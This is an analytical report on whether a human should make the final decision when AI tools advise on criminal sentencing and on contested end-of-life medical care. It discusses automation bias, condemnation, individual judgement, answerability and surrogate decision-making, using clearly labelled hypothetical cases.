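# Leaving the final decision to humans: artificial intelligence in criminal sentencing and bioethics

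## What it means to leave the final decision to a human

Courts and hospitals now use software to help make decisions about individual people. Scoring tools estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Medical models estimate how likely a patient is to survive, and some recommend a course of treatment. A widely held view would allow all of this as long as a human makes the final decision. This condition matters most where a wrong decision does grave harm and where people disagree about what would make a decision right. Criminal sentencing and ethically contested medical care both meet this description, though for different reasons, and conclusions about one may not apply to the other.

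### A fraud sentence and a ventilator

Suppose a Virginia court has convicted a woman of fraud, and the state's sentencing guidelines recommend incarceration. A probation officer or prosecutor then fills out a further worksheet, Section D. *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders* explains that the worksheet is meant to find which drug, fraud and larceny offenders facing incarceration under the guidelines are least likely to receive another felony conviction, and to recommend them for some form of diversion. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* calls the instrument the Nonviolent Risk Assessment and describes it as a test of eligibility for alternative sentencing. The alternatives in the Virginia statute, reproduced by FindLaw, include fines, home incarceration with electronic monitoring, community service and probation. The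 woman's score is low, and the recommendation is probation. The judge may still send her to prison, since the guidelines are discretionary.

Section D is a risk assessment instrument, a scoring tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The makers of such tools typically study past defendants, find facts that correlated with later convictions, and give each fact points. Whoever completes the form adds up the points for the new defendant. A low total means that past offenders with similar answers were seldom convicted again. It doesn't guarantee that this woman won't reoffend, and it doesn't measure what her fraud deserves. Somebody also had to choose the cut-off that turns a total into a recommendation, and that choice depends on how much risk the public should bear to keep one more offender out of prison.

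The medical case is likewise invented. A man of seventy has lain unconscious on a ventilator for two weeks and left no written instructions. A model that draws on the records of earlier patients puts his chance of leaving hospital alive at four per cent and recommends that the intensive care team withdraw life support. One physician thinks the estimate too low. The patient's daughter is his surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who cannot decide for himself, and she is unsure what he would have wanted. (Some researchers have proposed a second kind of model for exactly this difficulty, a patient preference predictor, which would estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen.)

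The team can ask for a clinical ethics consultation, in which ethicists or a committee advise staff, patients and families on a morally contested medical decision. Like the model's output, this advice is not binding. A consultant might speak with the physicians and the daughter, ask what the patient used to say about illness and dependence, and help them separate disagreements about the prognosis from disagreements about values.

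In the fraud case, the law makes one identifiable official responsible for the sentence. In the ventilator case, the physicians and the daughter each have a claim to decide, so a rule that "a human" must have the last word doesn't settle which human. The cases also differ in what people can learn afterwards. If the woman gets probation, the court will eventually find out whether she reoffended. If the team withdraws the ventilator, the patient will almost certainly die, and nobody will know whether he would have been among the four in a hundred.

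### Technological humility

In this report, leaving the final decision to a human means that no outcome takes effect until a person with authority to reject the machine's advice has decided. This definition does not specify how long the person must deliberate or how well they must understand the tool, although legal definitions of human oversight often add such requirements. A human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation is an override. An arrangement can meet the definition even if no override ever occurs, as long as overrides are possible.

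One rationale for leaving the final decision to a human is technological humility. This means designing a system on the assumption that its makers cannot foresee all its errors or settle all the values at stake, and therefore keeping some decisions with people. The idea has no single source. The term covers related views from science policy, medical ethics, engineering and AI research, whose authors were addressing different problems.

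The phrase recalls *Technologies of Humility* (2003), by Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law. She used "technologies" to mean methods, or "institutionalized habits of thought", for dealing with what experts do not know and cannot control. She contrasted them with "technologies of hubris", the predictive methods that governments rely on, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. In her account, the predictive methods draw attention to known dangers at the expense of unknown ones. They also hide value judgements behind claims of objectivity, which shuts out people who cannot argue in the experts' terms. Finally, they handle challenges to their own starting assumptions badly. For example, toxicologists spent years refining their tests of single chemicals while ordinary people were exposed to many chemicals at once.

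Jasanoff proposed to complement prediction with public deliberation around four focal points, each tied to a plain question.

- Framing: what is the purpose? A policy that defines its problem too narrowly will produce a solution with the same defect.
- Vulnerability: who will be hurt? Analysts tend to sort people into risk groups and lose sight of history, place and social ties, which affect how well a given person withstands harm.
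- Distribution: who benefits? Jasanoff complained that governments often bring in ethics committees at the end of the pipe, to reassure the public about a technology whose social and economic effects nobody has examined.
- Learning: how can we know? Institutions that agree that something failed may still disagree about why, and the explanation that the powerful favour may differ from the one that excluded groups would give.

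These questions suit a sentencing commission or a hospital board that is deciding whether to adopt a tool at all. A commission that took them up would ask, for instance, why its form measures reconviction but leaves out the effect of prison on an offender's children. Jasanoff, however, was writing about how citizens should take part in governing technology, and she offered no rule about who decides an individual case. Public participation and a final human decision can each exist without the other. Virginians might debate the worksheet at length, agree on its purpose and cut-off, and then vote to let the score fix the sentence. That would go a long way towards the participation Jasanoff wanted, but it would abolish the final human decision. A judge can also have full power to reject a score from a tool that the public has never discussed.

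A more recent idea of this kind comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) advises designers to assume that their design will be wrong in places, and to "design for correctability, not for correctness". The paper compares this with constitutions, which it argues last because they have workable procedures for amendment. The advice supports some kind of human supervision, but it does not by itself support a human decision in every case. A hospital that reviews its model's errors every quarter and revises the model has made the system correctable, but this does not help the patient who is on a ventilator today.

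### Uncertain machines and limited authority

In medicine, writers on humility often focus on the machine's output. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, argue that medical AI should show the uncertainty of its predictions and the limits of its data. They suggest that when a recommendation also depends on a patient's own experience, the system should mark a "scope boundary" to show that this knowledge is missing. They add that software has no virtues, and that designers can only shape its output so that physicians are more inclined to reflect.

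*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a largely fictional assistant. It shows a trainee doctor a 72 per cent probability that a patient has fluid in the lungs, with a margin of 11 points and a notice that its training data came mostly from younger patients. *How to create “humble” AI* (MIT News) reports that members of the same group have devised a score that checks a model's confidence against the difficulty of the case. When the confidence is higher than the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch and request further tests or a specialist.

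All of this concerns what the machine displays, not what an institution permits it to do. A hospital could let a model with well-calibrated uncertainty order treatment by itself, and a court could give no authority to a crude form that prints only the word "low". The difference matters in practice when a system refers only its low-confidence cases to a human. The machine's estimate of its own reliability then determines which cases a human sees, and no one reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

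Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues partly close this gap. They sort cases by clinical complexity and stakes, and add "humility checkpoints" that send life-threatening or irreversible decisions to a human even when the case looks simple. Under that rule, the ventilator decision would go to the team regardless of the model's confidence. An institution can define in advance which outcomes are grave enough to require this, but somebody must still make sure that the software identifies those cases.

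Aviation engineers wrote this rule into a design standard much earlier. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard, advises that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Higher levels of automation are acceptable where both are low.

### Five arrangements

The same standard lists ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. Five arrangements are enough to show the important differences for courts and hospitals.

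| Arrangement | The fraud sentence | The ventilator | Final human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The judge passes sentence without a risk score | The team and the daughter decide without a model | Yes |
| Human with advice | The judge reads the recommendation of probation, then passes sentence | The team and the daughter see the estimate and recommendation, then decide | Yes |
| Machine decides unless a human objects | Probation takes effect after seven days unless the judge blocks it | Withdrawal goes ahead after six hours unless a physician or the daughter stops it | No |
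| Machine decides, with appeal to a human | The score fixes the sentence, and either side may then ask a judge to change it | Withdrawal follows the model's output, and the daughter may take the matter to a committee | No |
| Machine alone | The score fixes the sentence for good | Withdrawal follows the model's output, and no one can contest it | No |

The third arrangement is the easiest to mistake for a final human decision, because a person can stop every outcome. But it does not ensure that anyone decides. If a judge lets the seven days run out, the sentence takes effect whether she studied the file and agreed, meant to read it and forgot, or was on holiday.

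An appeal comes after the outcome has taken effect, so a judge who hears the fraud offender's appeal can change the sentence but cannot give back months already spent in prison. An appeal cannot help the man on the ventilator unless it suspends the withdrawal. Even if every appeal suspended the outcome, only the people who appealed would get a human decision, so protection would depend on knowing how to appeal.

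Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that sentencing by machine alone is morally permissible in principle, because a well-designed system would come closer to the just sentence than humans do.

The second arrangement covers a wide range. A tool may set out every available option, cut the list to two or three, recommend one, or prepare an order that needs only a signature. All of these meet the definition because a person still has the authority to refuse. Yet a judge who chooses between two sentences on a screen may never consider a third, and a physician who signs a prepared order does less than one who writes it. The FAA standard places systems that carry out an action as soon as the user approves it at a separate level, and its advice for high-risk tasks rules them out.

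### Too much trust and too little

A person may have the formal authority to reject an AI system's advice but lack the time, information or incentive to do so, which makes the review nominal. A judge with forty cases to hear in a morning and no access to the reasons behind a score lacks both the time and the information to evaluate it. A physician who must write a long justification for every override, but nothing when she agrees, has less incentive to override.

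People also misjudge advice when conditions are good. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the judge grants probation because of the low score despite credible evidence in the file that the woman is already planning another fraud. In an omission error, the person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when the team overlooks a treatable infection because no alert appeared. Laboratory experiments have produced both kinds of error, and MIT News mentions studies in which intensive care physicians deferred to systems they thought reliable, even against their own intuition.

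The opposite failing is undue distrust, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion. The FAA standard calls one form of it disuse, which means ignoring an automated aid or turning it off. Frequent false alarms are a common cause, because after enough of them users stop responding to the true ones. A judge who disregards every risk score on principle will sometimes imprison people whom a sound instrument correctly identified as safe to release. Starke and colleagues point out that in medicine, overreliance and systematic dismissal can both harm patients.

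A researcher can learn little from the number of times a judge overrides a tool alone. A judge who agrees with the tool in 95 per cent of cases may be deferring to it, or she may have checked its advice and found it right in most of them. A judge who often departs from it may be correcting its errors or adding her own. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to know what the judge would have done without the advice, and needs a standard for a good decision. When the withdrawal of life support is contested, people may disagree about that standard.

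### Conditional and unconditional arguments

Some arguments for leaving the final decision to a human are conditional, meaning that they fail if the machine becomes reliably better than people. One is that the judge should decide because she will notice facts that the worksheet leaves out. A better instrument might take in those facts and weigh them more consistently than she does. The FAA rule is also conditional, because it ties the limit on automation to uncertainty and risk. Thomsen's case for automated sentencing defeats arguments of this type if its premise about accuracy holds.

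An unconditional argument is meant to hold even if the machine never errs. Someone might argue that the state may take away a person's liberty only through another person who judges her and can answer to her for it, or that a daughter's part in deciding how her father dies belongs to her even if a model would choose better. Because such claims do not depend on how accurate the software is, a critic has to show that the supposed duty does not exist, or that it matters less than the errors people would make in fulfilling it.

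Some arguments are hard to classify. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter that compares human and machine judges, asks which better achieves legitimacy. That standard goes beyond predictive accuracy, but a machine could in principle still meet it better than a human. Technological humility is also hard to classify. Part of it is the claim that designers cannot foresee every error, which weakens as a system builds up a long and well-audited record. It also includes the claim that designers cannot settle every value at stake. This may hold however good the record is, because even many correct survival estimates cannot establish how slim a chance of recovery is worth another month on a ventilator.

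Nominal review weakens both types of argument, but not equally. If the judge signs whatever the worksheet recommends, she catches no errors, so the conditional argument for her presence fails. An unconditional argument also fails if it requires a person to weigh the case. It might survive if it requires only a named official who can be held accountable, since the judge's signature is still on the order. It is much less clear whether an offender gains anything from an official who answers for a decision she did not really make.

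## Arguments for a human decision in criminal sentencing

People argued about whether computers should sentence offenders long before any court had a computer capable of doing so. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that some tasks should not be given to computers, however capable they are. Three years later, the philosopher James Moor replied that the answer depends largely on competence, and that people need to keep only the choice of basic goals and values. Later writers have added arguments about condemnation, individual judgement, accountability and the authority of the state, but the disagreement between Weizenbaum and Moor underlies all of them.

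### Weizenbaum and Moor

Weizenbaum's objection in the book concerned how a computer acquires its knowledge. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review by the prominent AI researcher, he repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. But people learn about the world by living in it as human beings, and a computer must learn in some other way. He argued that its intelligence will therefore always be alien to a certain range of human affairs, including the judging of people. He allowed that computers might sometimes reach "correct" judicial decisions, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

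The Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* traces this to a distinction between deciding, which is computation that could eventually be programmed, and choosing, which comes from judgement and takes in emotions and other things that calculation doesn't cover. Adding up the points on the Virginia worksheet is deciding, while settling what the woman's fraud deserves is choosing.

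Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a therapy program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. The same concern could apply to an offender who receives exactly the right sentence from a program. This concern is partly a prediction about how people react, which surveys can test.

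Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power to do so. People can also give a computer the power to decide, and Moor wanted them to examine evidence of its competence first. A record of wins is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses. When a professor grades essays, the standards are too fuzzy for anyone to count the correct decisions, so an assessor has to examine the reasons behind them. Sentencing also lacks clear standards. Moor thought that a computer could still show its competence in such decisions by the quality of its justifications. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could show which rules had led to a conclusion. In an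 early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

This was also his answer to the objection that a computer is an outsider. An informed outsider can be competent, as a foreign physician may be, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be good at choosing the drug. The comparison is less convincing for judges than for doctors, because bacteria respond to a drug in the same way whoever prescribes it, whereas a judge has to decide what somebody's conduct meant. Whether an outsider can do that well is the point in dispute.

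Moor then examined and rejected three rules that might limit computers. One of them, that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, is close to the principle of a final human decision. He imagined a time when computers drive cars far more safely than people do and the accident rate soars whenever a person takes over. In that case, he argued, it would be better to remove the override. The example works because anyone can count crashes. To abolish judicial overrides on the same ground, a sentencing commission would have to count unjust sentences, which would require agreement on what makes a sentence just.

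Moor did accept that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because no further goals exist by which anyone could check the answer. He thought this ruled out little, since people seldom revise their basic goals. *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a later paper on his article, disputes this, arguing that values are too intertwined with computer decision-making for anyone to separate them. For example, every time a clerk adds up a score on the Virginia worksheet, the cut-off applies somebody's view of acceptable risk.

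Weizenbaum's argument unconditionally supports a human decision in every case. Moor's argument is unconditional only in requiring humans to decide the aims of sentencing, and its support for a human decision in individual cases is conditional. Under Moor's argument, a machine could sentence the woman as long as people had written its goals.

### Condemnation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment differs from a mere penalty because it expresses a community's resentment and disapproval. A parking fine and a prison sentence both impose a burden, but only the prison sentence carries a stigma. *Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 article in Criminal Justice Ethics, turns this idea into a four-step argument about machines.

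1. Sentencing should express the community's condemnation of a crime, in proportion to how wrong the crime was.
2. Condemnation requires someone who condemns, and it must be public.
3. A judge who always adopts a machine's recommendation has formed no view of the crime.
4. His sentences therefore condemn no one.

The first premise rests largely on what condemnation does for victims. When a state doesn't respond to a serious crime, it appears to accept what happened to the victims, whereas an official response shows that their community takes their rights seriously. The response must also match the seriousness of the crime. If a court gave a cigarette thief and a racist serial killer the same sentence, it would treat the thief unfairly and belittle the killer's victims.

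The article supports its third premise with two imagined judges. Judge Judy weighs every case herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR, which picks the appropriate sentence exactly as well as Judy does, and he always follows it, though no law requires him to. Joe is responsible for choosing to rely on the program, but the individual sentences are not attributable to him in the philosopher Gary Watson's sense, because they do not come from his own reasoning and values. If ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, the biased sentences would not be evidence of Joe's attitudes. It would make sense to ask Joe why he defers to the program, but not why he gave a particular woman four years rather than two.

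Critics of Feinberg doubt that condemnation can justify punishment, because a public statement could express disapproval without imprisoning anyone. *Justice by Algorithm* can accept this objection, because even if prison is justified on other grounds, such as reducing crime, a court still has to pass sentence, and the condemnation in the sentence adds no further harsh treatment. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has argued that a state complicit in the injustices behind a crime may lack the standing to condemn the criminal. If so, the first premise fails for that state. The article replies that officials should keep control even there, because hypocrisy is easier to see in a person's decision than in the output of an opaque program.

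The second premise poses a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants judges to keep a role in sentencing, because it requires only a condemner, and the article concedes that this could be someone other than a judge. The article rejects a requirement that judges have meaningful control over sentences as too narrow, and as hard to meet given how readily people defer to automated advice. It also rejects "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, as too broad, because a private programmer has no standing to condemn on everyone's behalf. It settles on "meaningful public control", which can be exercised by judges or by members of a public agency who design the software, provided that they understand why it gives the sentences it does. That condition is demanding, since machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and the workings of COMPAS, a commercial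 risk tool used in several American jurisdictions, are a trade secret. A private firm could build an acceptable tool only under close democratic direction.

Designers probably cannot condemn in the way the first premise requires. An official who sets the weight for fraud has never heard of this woman's fraud and can express a view only of fraud in general, which the criminal statute already does. If a sentence must express how wrong the offender's own act was, someone must have considered that act, so the argument still supports a human decision. A published tariff would be enough if the sentence only had to express a view of that class of act.

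The article's version of the argument does not depend on AI being worse than a judge, since the article stipulates that ProTRACTOR is as good as a competent one. But the argument supports having humans write the rules more than having them make the final decision. Judge Joe formally makes the final decision, since he can refuse the advice, yet he fails the article's test. A fully automated system from a public agency might pass it.

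### Individual judgement

Aristotle remarked that nobody can pronounce rightly in general terms on some matters, including human behaviour. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), by Reuben Binns, connects this with the idea that an official should assess a person on her own merits rather than by a rule drawn from similar people who came before. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls this individualised justice, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) bases its case for human involvement on this idea. It argues that only human judgement can provide this part of justice, because a just sentence has to respond to the particular case without generalising from earlier ones, and an algorithm can only generalise.

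Suppose the woman forged invoices to pay off a violent man who was threatening her brother, and then reported herself to the police. The worksheet has no line for this, and its designers could hardly have included one for every such history. A judge can hear the story, see why it matters, and depart from the recommendation. According to Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, courts have traditionally based their claim to credibility on close examination of the individual, while the claim made for predictive algorithms rests on facts about populations.

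One objection is that judges generalise too. A judge's experience consists of earlier cases, and when she thinks a defendant seems sorry, she is comparing him with others who did or did not reoffend. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this by training a separate machine-learning model on each magistrate judge's decisions, identifying the variables that matter most to that judge, and checking whether similar cases are decided alike. They see the debate about algorithms as a version of an older one about rules and standards. Rules are predictable but can miss the circumstances of a case, which flexible standards are meant to take into account.

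A judge may study each file carefully, find that most cases are ordinary, and so make decisions that a simple model could reproduce almost entirely. The match in outcomes would not be enough to show that defendants get little individual judgement from her. To defend individual judgement, one need only claim that she can stop generalising when a case calls for it, and the evidence for that would be in the cases the model got wrong. Manchanda and colleagues themselves propose looking for such cases, so that courts can concentrate on the decisions where individual standards explain more than rules do.

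Binns raises two further difficulties for his own position. First, individual justice has to coexist with consistency, but the more closely a judge attends to one woman's history, the less her sentence will resemble the next woman's. Second, human judgement may be unevenly distributed. If one defendant's lawyer brings out the story about the brother and another's does not, both defendants have the same formal access to a judge, but only one benefits from it. A court could reduce this unevenness by requiring judges to ask every defendant the same open questions, though judges would then spend more time on cases where the answers change nothing.

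The version of this argument that relies on a judge noticing what the form omits is weaker now that a language model can read the whole file, including a letter about the brother. Binns makes a stronger claim, which does not depend on how accurate the model is. He holds that giving it more facts does not help, because its output still comes from patterns in other people's cases. This assumes that a judge's trained perception is different in kind, which nobody has settled. If it is, the argument supports a human decision in each case. Having humans write the rules would not be enough, because the objection is to sentencing by rule.

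### Answerability

When a court takes away someone's liberty, that person can reasonably demand that somebody explain the decision and answer for it, which a computer cannot do. Moor pointed out that computers may cause outcomes but bear no legal or moral responsibility for them and cannot be sued. A judge is identifiable and gives reasons, and the judge's decisions can be appealed. It therefore seems that a judge should decide.

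*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist of technology Madeleine Elish, is the best-known warning that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for failures over which he had little control, while the technology and the organisation behind it escape. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish drew her cases from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In a courtroom, a judge with forty cases in a morning would be most likely to end up in this position. If she adopts a faulty score, her name is on the order, and neither the firm that built the tool nor the commission that chose the cut-off appears in the news. Judges can also shift blame to the tool, since following a high score gives them an excuse that overriding a low one does not. Either way, the public can see from the signature whom to blame,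 but cannot tell from it who made the decision.

The best reply is to require judges to do more than sign off on the sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), Tamez and Symons argue that judges' standing depends heavily on their role in giving reasons, and that opaque tools erode it. A judge who cannot explain why a score was high has no reason of her own to offer. They would keep AI in a supporting role, use systems that judges can understand, and train judges to use them. But their argument alone is weak support for a permanent rule, because they treat the dignity of an office as a social status that can rise or fall, and allow that for some roles a decline might be a good thing.

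Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) offers a firmer argument for a human decision. She separates accountability for mistakes from the duty to make a decision and feel its seriousness. Judges, doctors and citizens have particular relationships with the people their decisions affect. Susienka argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that life and tells the defendant so. Handing the task to a machine denies the defendant this recognition, even if every expert agrees that the machine was right. It also harms judges, whose capacity for moral judgement weakens as they stop exercising it.

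Susienka argues for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would leave the boundaries to public deliberation. These limits make her claim less vulnerable, but a critic can still ask what offenders gain from the judge's sense of gravity, particularly if they receive longer sentences than the machine would have given. An innocent man might prefer a reliable program to an anguished judge who convicts him. If the right means that some people spend extra years in prison, its defender has to explain why recognition justifies this, and why those people may not waive the right.

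Answerability therefore covers two separate arguments. The first is that there must be someone to blame or sue for an error, which matters only if the machine can err. Human authorship of the rules might also be enough to meet this demand, since the state could accept liability for the tool and compensate people for its errors. Moor placed the responsibility on the people who delegate, who must keep asking how the computer has been shown to be competent and why it is better to use it. The second argument, Susienka's, applies even if the machine never errs. It requires a person to decide the case, and by her standard nominal review is no better than no review.

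### The authority of the state

The fourth argument is about who is entitled to punish. Sentencing is an exercise of state power. Only people appointed by law may exercise that power, and no legal system has appointed a machine. ProTRACTOR's output is therefore not a sentence, just as a law professor's opinion on the woman's case is not a sentence. Moor's distinction between power and ability applies here, because the professor may well be more able than the judge but lacks the power to sentence.

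But the same separation makes this argument easy to answer, because if the legislature can appoint judges, perhaps it can also give a program's output the force of a sentence. Legislatures already limit what judges may decide by setting maximum penalties and, for some offences, mandatory sentences. When a statute fixes the sentence for murder, people still regard the sentence as an act of the state.

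Defenders can instead make the more fundamental argument that the legislature has no right to delegate sentencing in this way, because a political community can act only through people who represent it. *Justice by Algorithm* discusses several accounts of what makes an official's act the community's own. They require the official to stay open to political guidance or keep within a mandate, and to act broadly in line with the community's values. These conditions exclude a secret commercial product that nobody in government controls, but they do not obviously exclude software that a public body has specified, published and kept under review. The claim that only a person can represent other people therefore needs an additional premise, which will probably have to come from the argument about condemnation or from Susienka.

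Neither version of the argument depends on accuracy, since the professor does not become a judge by being right more often. But the legal version holds only until the law changes. It also requires very little of the judge. The right official's signature makes the order valid whether or not she read the file, so nominal review is more likely to satisfy this argument than any of the others. The deeper version supports public authorship of the rules.

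### Actual courts and ideal courts

Vincent Chiao, a philosopher of criminal law, objects to how such comparisons are usually made. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* reports his view that computers should be compared with the system they would replace, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. Judge Judy is such an ideal. She does her best to consider every relevant factor, so something is unsurprisingly lost when Joe takes her place. The woman in Virginia may instead appear before a judge who spends six minutes on her file and applies the usual sentence for her offence. That judge is hardly condemning her particular fraud or recognising what is at stake in her life.

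Chiao's demand does little to weaken the argument from state authority, because a hurried judge still holds office. It does more to weaken the arguments from condemnation, individual judgement and Susienka's kind of answerability, which all depend on something that a judge must actually do. Their defenders can reply that six-minute hearings should be made longer. This is fair, but a government that will not pay for longer hearings still has to choose between its existing judges and a machine.

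According to the chapter, reforms can proceed by small improvements on the status quo, but one cannot call a change an improvement without knowing what it is meant to approach. These two positions are more compatible than the disagreement between their proponents suggests. We need an ideal to know what to measure, and the machine then has to do better than actual courts on that measure. If the ideal includes a judge's considered condemnation, we have to measure how often real judges provide it, which is separate from how often they predict reoffending correctly.

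### When a machine would be good enough

Testing any of the conditional arguments requires a standard for what would make a machine "better" than a judge. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, sets aside transparency, discrimination and cost to consider only how well the tool does its job, and finds that the two most natural standards fail.

Ryberg objects to judging risk assessment instruments by accuracy alone, though it is the obvious measure, because some errors do more harm than others. A false positive on a Covid test keeps a healthy person at home for a few days, while a false negative leaves an infected person free to spread the disease. A less accurate test may therefore be preferable if it makes fewer of the more harmful errors. The same reasoning applies to risk assessment in sentencing.

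| | Would not reoffend, but the tool predicts that they will | Would reoffend, but the tool predicts that they will not | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Tool B | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Tool A is more accurate. If the court gives a longer term to everyone the tool predicts will reoffend, Tool A needlessly keeps 11 more people in prison than Tool B, but it catches 15 more who would have committed another crime. Let *p* be the harm of one needless extra term and *c* the harm of one missed reoffence. Tool B is the better choice whenever 15*p* + 5*c* is greater than 4*p* + 20*c*, that is, whenever *p* is more than about 1.4 times *c*. Data about the tools cannot determine the ratio of *p* to *c*.

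Ryberg explains why it is so hard to weigh a missed reoffence against a needless extra term. How serious a missed reoffence is depends on the crime, which may be shoplifting or rape. How bad a needless extra term is depends on whether it exceeds the most punishment the offender deserves. Many theorists of punishment believe in such a limit, but they have said little about where it lies for a burglar or a murderer, and the few proposals have attracted heavy criticism.

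A program that determines the sentence itself cannot be evaluated only by whether it gives the same sentences as human judges would. Judges in the same jurisdiction punish the same crime differently, so it is unclear which of them the program should match. And if the courts of some state punish burglary too harshly, a program that copied them perfectly would do so as well.

Ryberg argues that nobody yet has an adequate measure for comparing sentencing by judges and machines, though he does not claim that the comparison is impossible. Without such a measure, neither Thomsen, who defends automated sentencing, nor his opponents can show which would sentence more justly. Ryberg notes that the problem remains even if a judge makes the final decision, because a court that adopts an advisory tool has to know whether the advice improves the judge's sentences. He mentions that courts in Malaysia have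 already tried algorithms that recommend sentences. Until there is a measure, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Moor held that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. That rule is sensible for a decision that can deprive a person of years of liberty, but it favours existing courts by default, however badly they perform.

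### Doubts about a right to a human decision

Some lawyers would give defendants an individual right to have a human decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observes that European law has embraced the idea in the General Data Protection Regulation and that American law is moving the same way, especially in criminal justice, although no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. Susienka lists Huq among the right's advocates, but Huq's article is mostly sceptical. Huq considers possible foundations for the right, including accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the harm that machine decisions may do to others, and concludes that none of them justifies it in general. He thinks people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court.

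A risk score is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about 30 in 100 people scored at 30 per cent go on to reoffend. Huq's proposal has practical advantages over requiring a human to approve the sentence. An offender could have an expert test the tool against past cases, and a ruling in her favour would help everyone the tool had scored. A right to a judge gives her one more opinion, perhaps from someone who makes the same mistakes as the software.

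Huq's proposal answers the conditional arguments fairly well. It does not answer Weizenbaum or Susienka, whose objections do not depend on whether the machine is right, and people who share their view will think the right he proposes remedies a different wrong. The proposal also suits predicting reoffending better than deciding what someone deserves. A court can check whether a prediction of reoffending came true, but no later event will show whether the woman deserved three years for the fraud.

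## Arguments for a human decision in clinical ethics

A biopsy can often show whether a program read a scan correctly, but no test can show whether the intensive care team should have taken the man of seventy off his ventilator. Researchers can check the survival estimate of four per cent against the records of similar patients, but not the judgement that this chance is too small to justify more treatment. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in advance care planning, calls such decisions "preference-sensitive" because they depend on what the patient prefers or on how a proxy interprets his preferences. Sentencing has no agreed right answer either, but a hospital must also settle which human decides.

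### Which human decides

An adult who can understand his options decides for himself, even if his doctors think he is choosing badly. Patients in intensive care can seldom do this. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports that most deaths there follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that very few of the patients can take part in that decision.

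Most American states assign a surrogate from a fixed order of relatives if the patient has not named one (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). The surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. If nobody can tell what the patient would have decided, the usual fallback is the patient's best interests. A daughter may therefore have the authority to decide, but she is not supposed to base the decision on her own wishes.

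Other legal systems divide authority differently. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* comes from a country where doctors deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests but need not follow an advance care plan or an appointed proxy. There, the physician would make the final decision about resuscitating the man, whatever his daughter said.

It matters which human decides, because clinicians, patients and surrogates often disagree. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites one study in which clinicians disagreed with patients or their surrogates about the right treatment in roughly a third of cases, and another in which the orders in the medical record matched the patient's stated wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time. If a physician approves a model's recommendation and the daughter acting as the patient's surrogate hears about it afterwards,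 a human has made the final decision, but in most of the United States it was the daughter's to make.

### Moral disagreement

Suppose two reasonable physicians on the team disagree. One believes that the man's life is worth preserving as long as any chance remains, and the other believes that prolonging his death harms him. A program that recommends a course of action has to weigh these considerations, and whoever sets the weights takes a side for every patient the program assesses.

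*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) asks, "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" Its example is the do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction not to restart a patient's heart. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have one, which the paper attributes to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. If a developer treats the gap as a bias and removes it, the model will override some patients' real wishes. Reproducing the gap will preserve the effects of the mistrust, and the developer cannot settle which to do by collecting more data.

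Human consultants have moral outlooks too, so disagreement alone is no reason to prefer how they weigh competing values to how a program does. But consultants' outlooks vary, whereas a single successful product could apply the same outlook in thousands of hospitals. Designers could reduce this danger by having the program set out several positions without choosing among them.

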